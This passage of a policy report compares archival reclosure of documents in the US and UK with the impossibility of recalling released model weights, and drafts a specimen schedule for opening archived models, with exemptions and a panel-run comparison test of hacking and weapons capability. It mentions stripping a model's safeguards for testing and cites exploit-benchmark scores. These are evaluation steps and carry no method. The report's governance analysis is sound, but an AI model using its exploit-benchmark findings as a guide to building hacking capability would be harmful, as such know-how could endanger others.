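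The second condition matters most for anything published in digital form. eCFR's *Classification prohibitions and limitations* treats information as "reasonably recoverable" only if the agency knows most of the people who hold it and can contact them. For a paper in a reading room, the agency must consider how long the paper was available, how much researchers used it, and whether anyone copied or publicised it. For an online document, it must consider how many times people opened it, in what form, and whether copies exist. The agency can only ask holders without security clearance to sign a statement accepting that they should not disclose the information.

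An older version of the rule required the agency to be able to retrieve every form of the information from the people who had it, but treated a reading-room copy as recovered once staff took it off the shelf. The audit had shown that removing the copy was not enough, since Aid already had photocopies.

Section 1.7(c) still does not cover secrets released without proper authority, the reason agencies gave for most of the removals after 1999. A separate rule requires the agency to consider whether removing such a paper from the archive would significantly reduce the harm or merely attract attention. If the information is more than 25 years old and the Archivist objects, the archive withdraws the paper temporarily and ISOO's director settles the dispute. The archive must also publish quarterly figures for both kinds of withdrawal, so an agency can no longer avoid notice by describing one as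 the other.

### How Britain closes an open file again

The UK's National Archives calls withdrawing an open record "reclosure", and usually does it to protect people named in the records. Its *Reclosure Policy* lets members of the public, government departments and its own staff ask for an open record to be closed. Staff may suspend access while they examine the record, and the online catalogue then shows it as "Access Under Review". A staff panel decides after considering how long the information has been public, whether people can find it elsewhere, and whether blacking out part of the record would be enough.

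The Advisory Council reviews a summary of the panel's decisions when the exemption requires officials to weigh the public interest. Decisions under other exemptions go to the archive's deputy chief executive, so no outsider checks them. Someone whose closure request is refused can appeal to the chief executive, but a reader who has lost access has to make a freedom of information request.

Unlike the American rule, the British policy does not require the archive to be able to recover copies. Withdrawing a file can still help protect privacy when copies remain in circulation. For example, if a court file gives the address of a woman who testified as a child, and three historians have photocopies, closing the file still stops a curious neighbour from finding her address there. Closing a file on a weapon design would not hide it from a foreign government if three photocopies were already in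 circulation, because the government would need only one.

Archives can easily take back too much. Alison McClean, a lecturer at the University of Bristol, found that more than 23,000 documents were under review in November 2023. Her paper *Access under review* describes the records of a 1935 trial, which the archive closed to protect the defendant's only child, who had already been dead for sixteen years. Members of the public requested six of the 470 reclosures in 2023, and a government department requested one. McClean objected that nobody outside the archive scrutinised the panel. The present policy, which the Advisory Council endorsed in 2025, partly addresses that criticism.

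In a larger case, the archive withdrew thousands of nuclear files without warning in late 2018, on the instruction of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, as South China Morning Post's *Access denied* reports. They included more than 1,700 files on the making of Britain's first atomic bombs. By October 2025 reviewers had returned over 70,000 files to the public and had fewer than 4,000 still to clear, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Review of nuclear archive records* (2025). The ministry can refuse freedom of information requests for the remaining files as too burdensome, so a researcher may have no way to hurry the review.

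### Why scans and downloads ended recall

Withdrawing a paper worked best when the only public copy was in one reading room. A reader had to travel there, order the right box and notice the right page, and some files went years without a request. If nobody had copied a paper, removing it made it secret again. If two people had, the archive had only those two to contact.

In 2005, after discovering that a researcher had posted declassified documents on the internet, CIA staff searched the boxes the documents had come from, read about 50,000 pages and removed 254 records. But anyone who had saved the researcher's files still had the text, and attentive readers could tell from the removals which documents the CIA cared about. The Information Security Oversight Office observed that a fifty-year-old paper often has no obvious connection with current security until an agency creates one by withdrawing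 it.

Britain's National Archives can remove online material that it released in error under its *Takedown policy*, and staff then refer the paper originals to the reclosure panel. This does not remove copies that other people have already downloaded. The American government could not take back the Social Security numbers in the 2025 Kennedy files for the same reason.

### The same test applied to weights

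A popular open-weight model fails nearly every part of the American recovery test. Download counts do not show who downloaded the model. Anyone can pass on an exact copy, and people also publish altered versions, compressed versions and combinations with other models. To recall the model, a company would have to find all of these. Announcing a recall would also prompt some people to save a copy.

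In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, under a licence that allowed almost any reuse. About a day later, the team took the weights down. It explained on X that it had forgotten to run a toxicity test, a check for abusive or hateful output that Microsoft required before release, and promised to republish the model after testing. But users had already downloaded the weights and reposted them on Hugging Face, and hosting companies continued to offer the largest version, as the licence allowed.

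No serious harm from WizardLM-2 has come to light, so the case is weak evidence of how much harm a mistaken release might do. It is good evidence about recall, because the conditions for recall were favourable. The company noticed its mistake within a day, had a simple reason for withdrawing the model, and controlled the only official copy.

Taking a model down can still reduce its use. Most users of the largest models depend on a few hosting companies, and some of those companies would stop offering a model if its maker warned them it was dangerous. Casual users might then switch to something else. As with the British court file, this helps when the harm comes from many careless people, but it does little against a capable group that has already saved the weights and has its own hardware.

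Lending copies to vetted institutions is different, because the keeper knows who has them. If a keeper lends a model to ten universities and then discovers a dangerous ability, it can contact all ten the same day. It cannot prove that every copy is gone, but it would meet the main condition of the American test, which it could not do after a public download. A keeper with doubts about a model therefore has a good reason to lend it for a while before publishing it.

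The keeper has to check a model before opening it, because nothing it does later can undo the release. If it delays a release by mistake, it can still publish the model the following month.

A wrongly released model may stop adding much danger while it is still available. Open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, so a premature release might add danger for months and then almost none, though the damage from an attack during those months could be permanent.

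### The cost of waiting

Testing a model before release is worthwhile if *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *w*, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *s* is the chance that the test would catch the danger, *H* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *w* is the harm from waiting for the test.

If a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and the test would catch half of such models, testing prevents a bad release one time in a hundred. It is then worth the wait if a bad release would do more than 100 times as much harm as the delay. For a weak old model with a 0.01% chance of being dangerous, a bad release would have to do more than 20,000 times as much harm as the delay. A pandemic could be that harmful, but it would be hard to claim that a model that can barely write a working program could do that much harm. The keeper still has to estimate the numbers, and people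 will disagree most about *p*, but having to write down an estimate will make it harder to treat every model as a likely catastrophe.

Keepers can easily underestimate the harm caused by delays because it falls on people they never meet, such as a student who changes her thesis topic and does not come back when the file reopens. The 2006 auditors found that researchers pressed for time often gave up on a box if they had to wait several days for it, and remarked that "access delayed can equate to access denied." Some people had been waiting up to four years for an answer about papers that the CIA had removed even though they contained no secrets.

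After the CIA's repeated searches, the papers in many of the 55 boxes were no longer in their original order. Historians use that order to work out who read what and when, and returning every sheet to the shelf does not restore it.

Archived models face similar losses. The software needed to run a model goes out of date, and the engineers who know its quirks leave the company. A person who believes a chatbot harmed a relative may run out of time to sue before an independent expert can examine the weights. The company may also close or stop paying for storage, which would make a delay meant to last two years as permanent as a release.

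The keeper can also use caution to justify holding a model indefinitely, because it is true every year that publishing is irreversible and waiting is not. That is a good reason to hold a model until someone has tested it, but a poor one after a large enough test has found nothing.

Irreversible release also benefits outsiders who want to study a model. Because Microsoft's recall of WizardLM-2 failed, they can still download a copy and run the test Microsoft forgot. Had the recall succeeded, they would have depended on Microsoft to keep the weights and grant them access.

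## Drafting an opening schedule for an archived model

A company can't take back weights once it has published them, so it should settle its rules for opening old models before the first one is due for release. The schedule below is an example written for this report, and no company, archive or government has adopted it. A drafter should treat its numbers as starting points and record the reason for any change. In this schedule, the company keeps its own weights, and "the panel" means an outside body of researchers, government evaluators and an archivist.

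### The specimen schedule

> *Clause 1. Coverage.* The schedule covers every model that the company has offered to customers or that its staff have used widely. Each dated version has its own entry on a public list, which the company updates within 30 days of a release, retirement or decision. A smaller model that the company trained on a closed model's answers opens no earlier than the closed model, unless the panel clears it separately. The schedule does not cover versions that customers trained on their own data.

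Smaller models follow the American rule for documents made from other documents, which take the latest opening date among their sources. The American 25-year deadline applies only to records chosen for permanent preservation. The schedule has no such limit because weights are cheap to store and a company has few models. Customers' own versions are different because they may contain private files. OpenAI already shuts these versions down when it shuts down the underlying model.

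> *Clause 2. Start of the closure period.* The closure period starts on the day the company first offered that version to any customer. If a model never had customers, the period starts at the end of its training.

A drafter can choose between three starting points, and the dates for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, show how far apart they can be:

| Starting point | Who can check it | How a company could delay it | Date for o3 |
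|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | Only the company | Train the model a little more | Not public |
| First release | Anyone | Postpone its own launch | 16 April 2025 |
| Retirement | Anyone, for each service separately | Keep one service or customer | 26 August 2026 in ChatGPT, 11 December 2026 in the API |

The ChatGPT date comes from *OpenAI Retired o3 From ChatGPT Today* (Park, 2026). The bylines on the site that published it appear to belong to AI writers, so a drafter should check the date against OpenAI's own notices.

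Starting the closure period at the end of training matches the risk most closely, because the weights stop changing then, but outsiders cannot verify that date. Retirement is public but happens in stages. Developers could still use GPT-4o months after it left ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the API shutdown date for the May 2024 version, and OpenAI has since set 14 January 2027 for two later versions. Some developers may also be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a single customer could keep a model in service for years.

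The best starting point for the closure period is the model's first release, because a company has strong reasons not to delay it. The American 25-year count similarly starts when an official writes a record, not when the agency stops using it. Counting from the latest change, as Britain does with the last paper in a file, would let a company postpone the opening by making minor updates.

> *Clause 3. Minimum period.* No model opens less than three years after its clock starts. The company can lengthen this period only for models it has not yet released.

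If a model stays in service for about sixteen months, opening its archive three years after release leaves another twenty months for its commercial secrets to lose value. Three years is also longer than the published estimates of the open-weight lag. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. These facts don't show that three years is better than two or four, so the company should publish its reasons, as the British government did in 2010. It should not copy the 72-year census rule, because the exemptions can protect individuals without keeping the whole archive closed.

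> *Clause 4. Steps of access.* Once a model leaves the company's standard service, anyone can submit questions for a frozen copy to answer, and approved researchers can run supervised experiments on the company's machines. The company answers applications within 20 working days using published criteria, and the panel hears appeals. After a model passes the comparison test, the company lends copies to at least three institutions for 90 days before it publishes the weights.

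The time limit matches the British limit for freedom of information requests. The loans come before publication because, at that stage, the company can still contact every holder if a borrower finds something the test missed. During the same 90 days, the company checks for personal details and the public can object. The clause does not allow selection by reputation, as the 1952 census agreement did, because a company could use such selection against its critics.

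> *Clause 5. Exemptions.* The company can ask the panel to keep a model closed on one of the grounds below if it applies at least six months before the minimum period ends. A testing backlog is not a ground. The panel publishes each decision with an end date, and the company must supply new evidence for a renewal.

| Ground | Evidence the company must give | Longest exemption |
|---|---|---|
| It still sells the model, or the weights would reveal a secret technique it still uses | Current sales, or a confidential description of the technique | One year, renewable twice |
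| The weights reveal personal information | Results of tests for leaks | Three years, renewable |
| It trained the model on private conversations without removing identifying details | A description of the training data | 100 years |
| A law, contract or government order forbids release | The text, where the law allows | One year, renewable while the obligation lasts |

The schedule takes advance applications and evidence of present harm from the American exemption system. It has no equivalent of the undated marking "Originating Agency's Determination Required", because officials used that marking out of habit.

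> *Clause 6. Models with no opening date.* The panel can take a model off the timetable only if a copy without safeguards could help someone cause mass casualties and the public cannot get similar help elsewhere. It reviews the model every year and publishes the result. When either condition ends, the model returns to the timetable. If the panel misses a review, the model stays closed and the public list shows that the review is overdue.

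Like Restricted Data, a model in this class stays closed if it is forgotten. But the schedule does not presume, as the nuclear rules do, that a whole subject is secret from the start. It also requires a review of each model, while the nuclear rules do not require a review of each document. A yearly review is not excessive, because a model's ranking can fall a long way within a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of 155 models when it came out in February 2026 and 37th of 240 by mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

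> *Clause 7. Comparison test.* In the last six months of the minimum period, the panel removes the model's safeguards and compares it to the best downloadable models. It tests their abilities in hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons separately. A model that fails in any of these areas stays closed, and the panel tests it again six months later.

The principle comes from the American rule that ties foreign nuclear information to comparable information about the United States. Automatic declassification without review would be reckless here.

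A restrictive licence cannot replace the test, because users may ignore its terms. Özcan and colleagues note allegations that people used Meta's downloadable models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

> *Clause 8. Final deadline.* Six years after the clock starts, the panel publishes a decision, based on test results less than six months old, either to open the model or to set a new decision date no more than two years away. If the company has not prepared the model for testing, the panel orders the work at the company's expense. The only exceptions are models with no opening date and models under a 100-year exemption.

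The final date is modeled on the law on the Kennedy assassination records. Unlike that law, the schedule does not allow open-ended postponements, so any new decision date must be no more than two years away.

> *Clause 9. Sale or failure.* When the company retires a model, it deposits an encrypted copy of the weights, with working code and settings, with a named custodian. It pays for ten years of storage in advance, and a separate body holds the key. Anyone who buys the company takes over the schedule and every date in it. If the company closes or stops maintaining its own copy, the custodian becomes the keeper. A model does not open because the company is sold, closes or stops maintaining its copy.

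A clause requiring the developer to deposit a copy of a model's weights at retirement protects them much as transfer to an archive protects British government files. Anthropic has promised to keep its weights for the company's lifetime, but the promise does not specify what a buyer would have to do. Depositing the copy at retirement avoids relying on a contract term that a bankruptcy court might block.

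The clause treats the end of a company differently from the death of a letter-writer. The writer's death removes much of the harm that opening a sealed letter could do, but a company's model is as dangerous after bankruptcy as it was before. The panel should also be able to delay the deposit of a very dangerous model until the custodian's security is good enough.

### Scores for three models

The scores below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark index that Epoch AI uses to estimate the open-weight lag. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 150 to GPT-5. It recalculates all the scores together when it adds data, so a model's score can change slightly even if that model hasn't been retested.

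The best downloadable model's estimated score in December 2026 is 162 to 168. This subtracts a gap of 5 to 11 points from 173, the highest score of any model in mid-November. Mozilla put the best open model 5 points behind the leader on 1 September, and Epoch's average gap for early 2026 was 8 points, with an upper error bound of 11. The true score could be lower, because a new closed leader usually widens the gap until better open models come out.

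| | Claude Opus 3 | o3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | March 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 3 September 2026 |
| Index score | Below 130 | 147 | 167 |
| Compared with the best downloadable model | More than 32 points behind | 15 to 21 points behind | Between 5 points ahead and 1 behind |
| Minimum period ends | March 2027 | 16 April 2028 | 3 September 2029 |
| Final deadline | March 2030 | 16 April 2031 | 3 September 2032 |
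| Likely result | Opens in 2027 | Opens in 2028, if OpenAI keeps the weights | Unknown |

Opus 3's score is inferred from the scale, because Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.5 three months later as a more capable model. Epoch AI gives o3 a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. Its September figure for Astra is 167.

### Claude Opus 3

Opus 3 would be the first of the three to fall due. If the minimum period ran from the model's retirement on 5 January 2026, it would end in January 2029. But Anthropic could argue that the period had not started, because every paying subscriber can still use the model. Counting from the model's release avoids this dispute.

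Anthropic would already have missed the September 2026 deadline to request an exemption. Any company adopting a schedule for old models therefore needs a transitional rule. The rule could spread the overdue models over two years, starting with the oldest, much as British departments worked through extra years of files.

Hosted access to Opus 3 already exists, but Anthropic's commitments do not include supervised experiments. An exemption for design secrets would depend on whether Anthropic still uses a technique that the weights would reveal, which outsiders cannot know. The amount of personal information the model can repeat is also not public.

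Opus 3 probably does not belong in the class with no opening date, and it should pass the comparison test. Its general score is low enough that a dangerous speciality is unlikely, but Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can score poorly on the index and still be very capable in its own field. The panel therefore has to run the test, though a small one might be enough for hacking. Suppose that Opus 3 solved 2 of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks, and a downloadable model solved 20. Opus 3 would be 27 percentage points behind even at the end of the 95% interval that favours it. Biology needs a separate test because the index does not measure help with weapons. If the panel passed Opus 3 in March 2027, Anthropic could publish the weights in June.

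### o3

OpenAI has not said publicly that it keeps o3's weights, so the first question is whether they will still exist in 2028. If OpenAI deletes them, the later clauses will have nothing to apply to.

If the weights survive, the closure period ends in April 2028, twenty months earlier than it would if OpenAI counted from the API shutdown. The public list should also address o3-pro, which OpenAI dates to June 2025, because if both products run on the same weights, opening one opens most of the other.

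Downloadable models caught up with o3 in general ability within about three months. A Qwen model that Alibaba published in July 2025 scored 145.8 on Epoch's index, which is inside o3's margin of error. The best downloadable models now score at least 15 points higher than o3. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. By that rough measure, the best downloadable models can now handle tasks about eight times as long as o3 can.

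OpenAI might ask for an exemption to protect design secrets. ChatGPT users saw only summaries of o3's reasoning, while anyone running the weights could read all of it and use it to train a competing model. Whether that would still matter in 2028 depends on how similar OpenAI's newer models are to o3. If a technique from o3 were still in use, the panel could keep the model closed for up to three more years.

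No public evidence suggests that o3 belongs in the class with no opening date, but its general score is not enough to determine whether it passes the comparison test. The panel would need to retrain a copy of o3 so that it stops refusing requests, then test it on weapons and hacking. For now, only OpenAI can do that. o3 is far enough behind current models that it should pass in hacking. The biology result is harder to predict because it depends on unpublished details of what the model learned.

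### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is still in service, so its minimum period, which ends in September 2029, has barely begun. On the general index, it may already have lost most of its advantage over downloadable models. Epoch AI finds the leading score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. If downloadable models improve at the same rate, they would close a five-point gap in about four months.

A schedule triggered by the index could therefore open Astra in spring 2027, which would be a serious mistake. OpenAI reports that Astra, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, scored 100% on ExploitBench in a test without production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, previously OpenAI's best model at hacking, scored 78.5%. In the government tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32%. The testers may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

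A perfect score also makes the benchmark useless for comparing models at this level. If a downloadable model reached 100% too, Astra could still be much better at harder attacks, so the panel would need new tasks that Astra sometimes fails.

The class with no opening date requires a risk of mass casualties, so Astra's Critical rating, which concerns hacking, would not put it there. Its ability to help with biological weapons could, and the panel should judge that when OpenAI retires the model. If the panel leaves Astra out of that class, the model stays on the ordinary timetable and the panel tests it in 2029.

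It may well pass by then. If the hacking lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI measured holds, someone could publish a model equal to Astra in 2027, but the lag may not hold after so large a leap. OpenAI would also have a stronger case for protecting Astra's design secrets than o3's. The panel could still be undecided in September 2032, when the final deadline would force it to publish a decision.

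### Who should decide

Four bodies could plausibly decide when a model opens:

| Body | Incentives | Expertise | Cost | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Protect its sales and secrets, or time a release to hurt a rival | Knows the model best | Lowest, since it has the staff and machines | Can change its own rules |
| Outside panel | Few direct interests, if the company does not choose or pay the members directly | Has to borrow or hire testers | Fees, secure rooms and computing | Whatever its contract provides |
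| National archive | Preserve the record and open it eventually | Strong on closure and access, weak on weapons | High, because it would need new machines and security | Strong over public records, usually none over a company's files |
| Regulator | Avoid blame for a disaster, which favours closure | Strong if it has a testing laboratory | Public money | Can compel and punish, where a law allows it |

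A company can decide fastest, but the public has little way to check its reasons. Z.ai, for example, set its own two-week delay for the weights of GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days by warning about downloadable models with near-frontier hacking skills. He may have been right, but OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and a rival on the panel would have the same conflict of interest.

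Governments already have much of the expertise. In the United States, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models in hacking, mathematics, software engineering and science. In Britain, AISI measured the gap in hacking ability internally before first publishing its analysis in July 2026.

Neither body can force a company to open or close a model based on its test results. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review for hacking risk covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones. An archived model is closed until its release, so a company could argue either way about whether the review applies. Any law that gives a regulator this job should explicitly mention the release of old weights.

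The best arrangement is for the company to prepare the model and pay, government laboratories to run the most dangerous tests, and the panel to decide. A national archive could keep the public list and, if it were secure enough, hold the custodian's copy. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar division for new models among developers, evaluators who set thresholds, and governments that enforce the rules.

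Until a law exists, the panel's power has to come from a contract. The company could agree to pay a fixed sum into a research fund each time it missed a due date. It could also pay for each model's review when it retires the model, because a panel that had to ask for money every year would find it harder to refuse the company's requests.

### Signs that a schedule is failing

A schedule can fail even when everyone follows the procedure. The clearest warning is an exemption that the panel renews in the same words without a new test. The public list should give the date of the latest evidence for each exemption, so that readers can spot old evidence without seeing the secret material. It should also show how often the panel refuses a request or shortens an exemption. If the panel has never done either, the company may be unusually careful, but the panel probably isn't checking its requests.

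Backlogs build up quickly. OpenAI lists 34 entries for models or small groups of versions that it will shut down between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027. Many are minor audio or image models that need only a brief check, but a panel that tested one entry a month would take almost three years to work through these four months of retirements. The panel should publish the number of models past their test date and the age of the oldest case. If it releases only weak models while requests for the famous ones wait, the average processing time will look good but researchers will have little to use.

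Changes to retirement dates matter even when closure periods run from release, because supervised access and the custodian's copy both depend on retirement. OpenAI recorded shutting down one GPT-4 version, gpt-4-1106-preview, on 26 March 2026, but the same page also gives its shutdown date as 23 October. It recorded shutting down a speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, on 23 July, but now lists it for shutdown on 6 January 2027. These may be postponements or clerical errors, and outsiders can't tell which. OpenAI also promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and published no reason beside the dates.

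A company can also avoid a schedule through the labels it gives its models. OpenAI can retire a "preview" model with as little as two weeks' notice, and it is about to withdraw one that it built for security work, gpt-5.5-cyber-preview. If a schedule covered only generally available models, the company could keep a specialised hacking model off the public list by continuing to call it a "preview". The panel should compare the list with the company's own shutdown notices at least twice a year and ask about every model that appears in only one of them.
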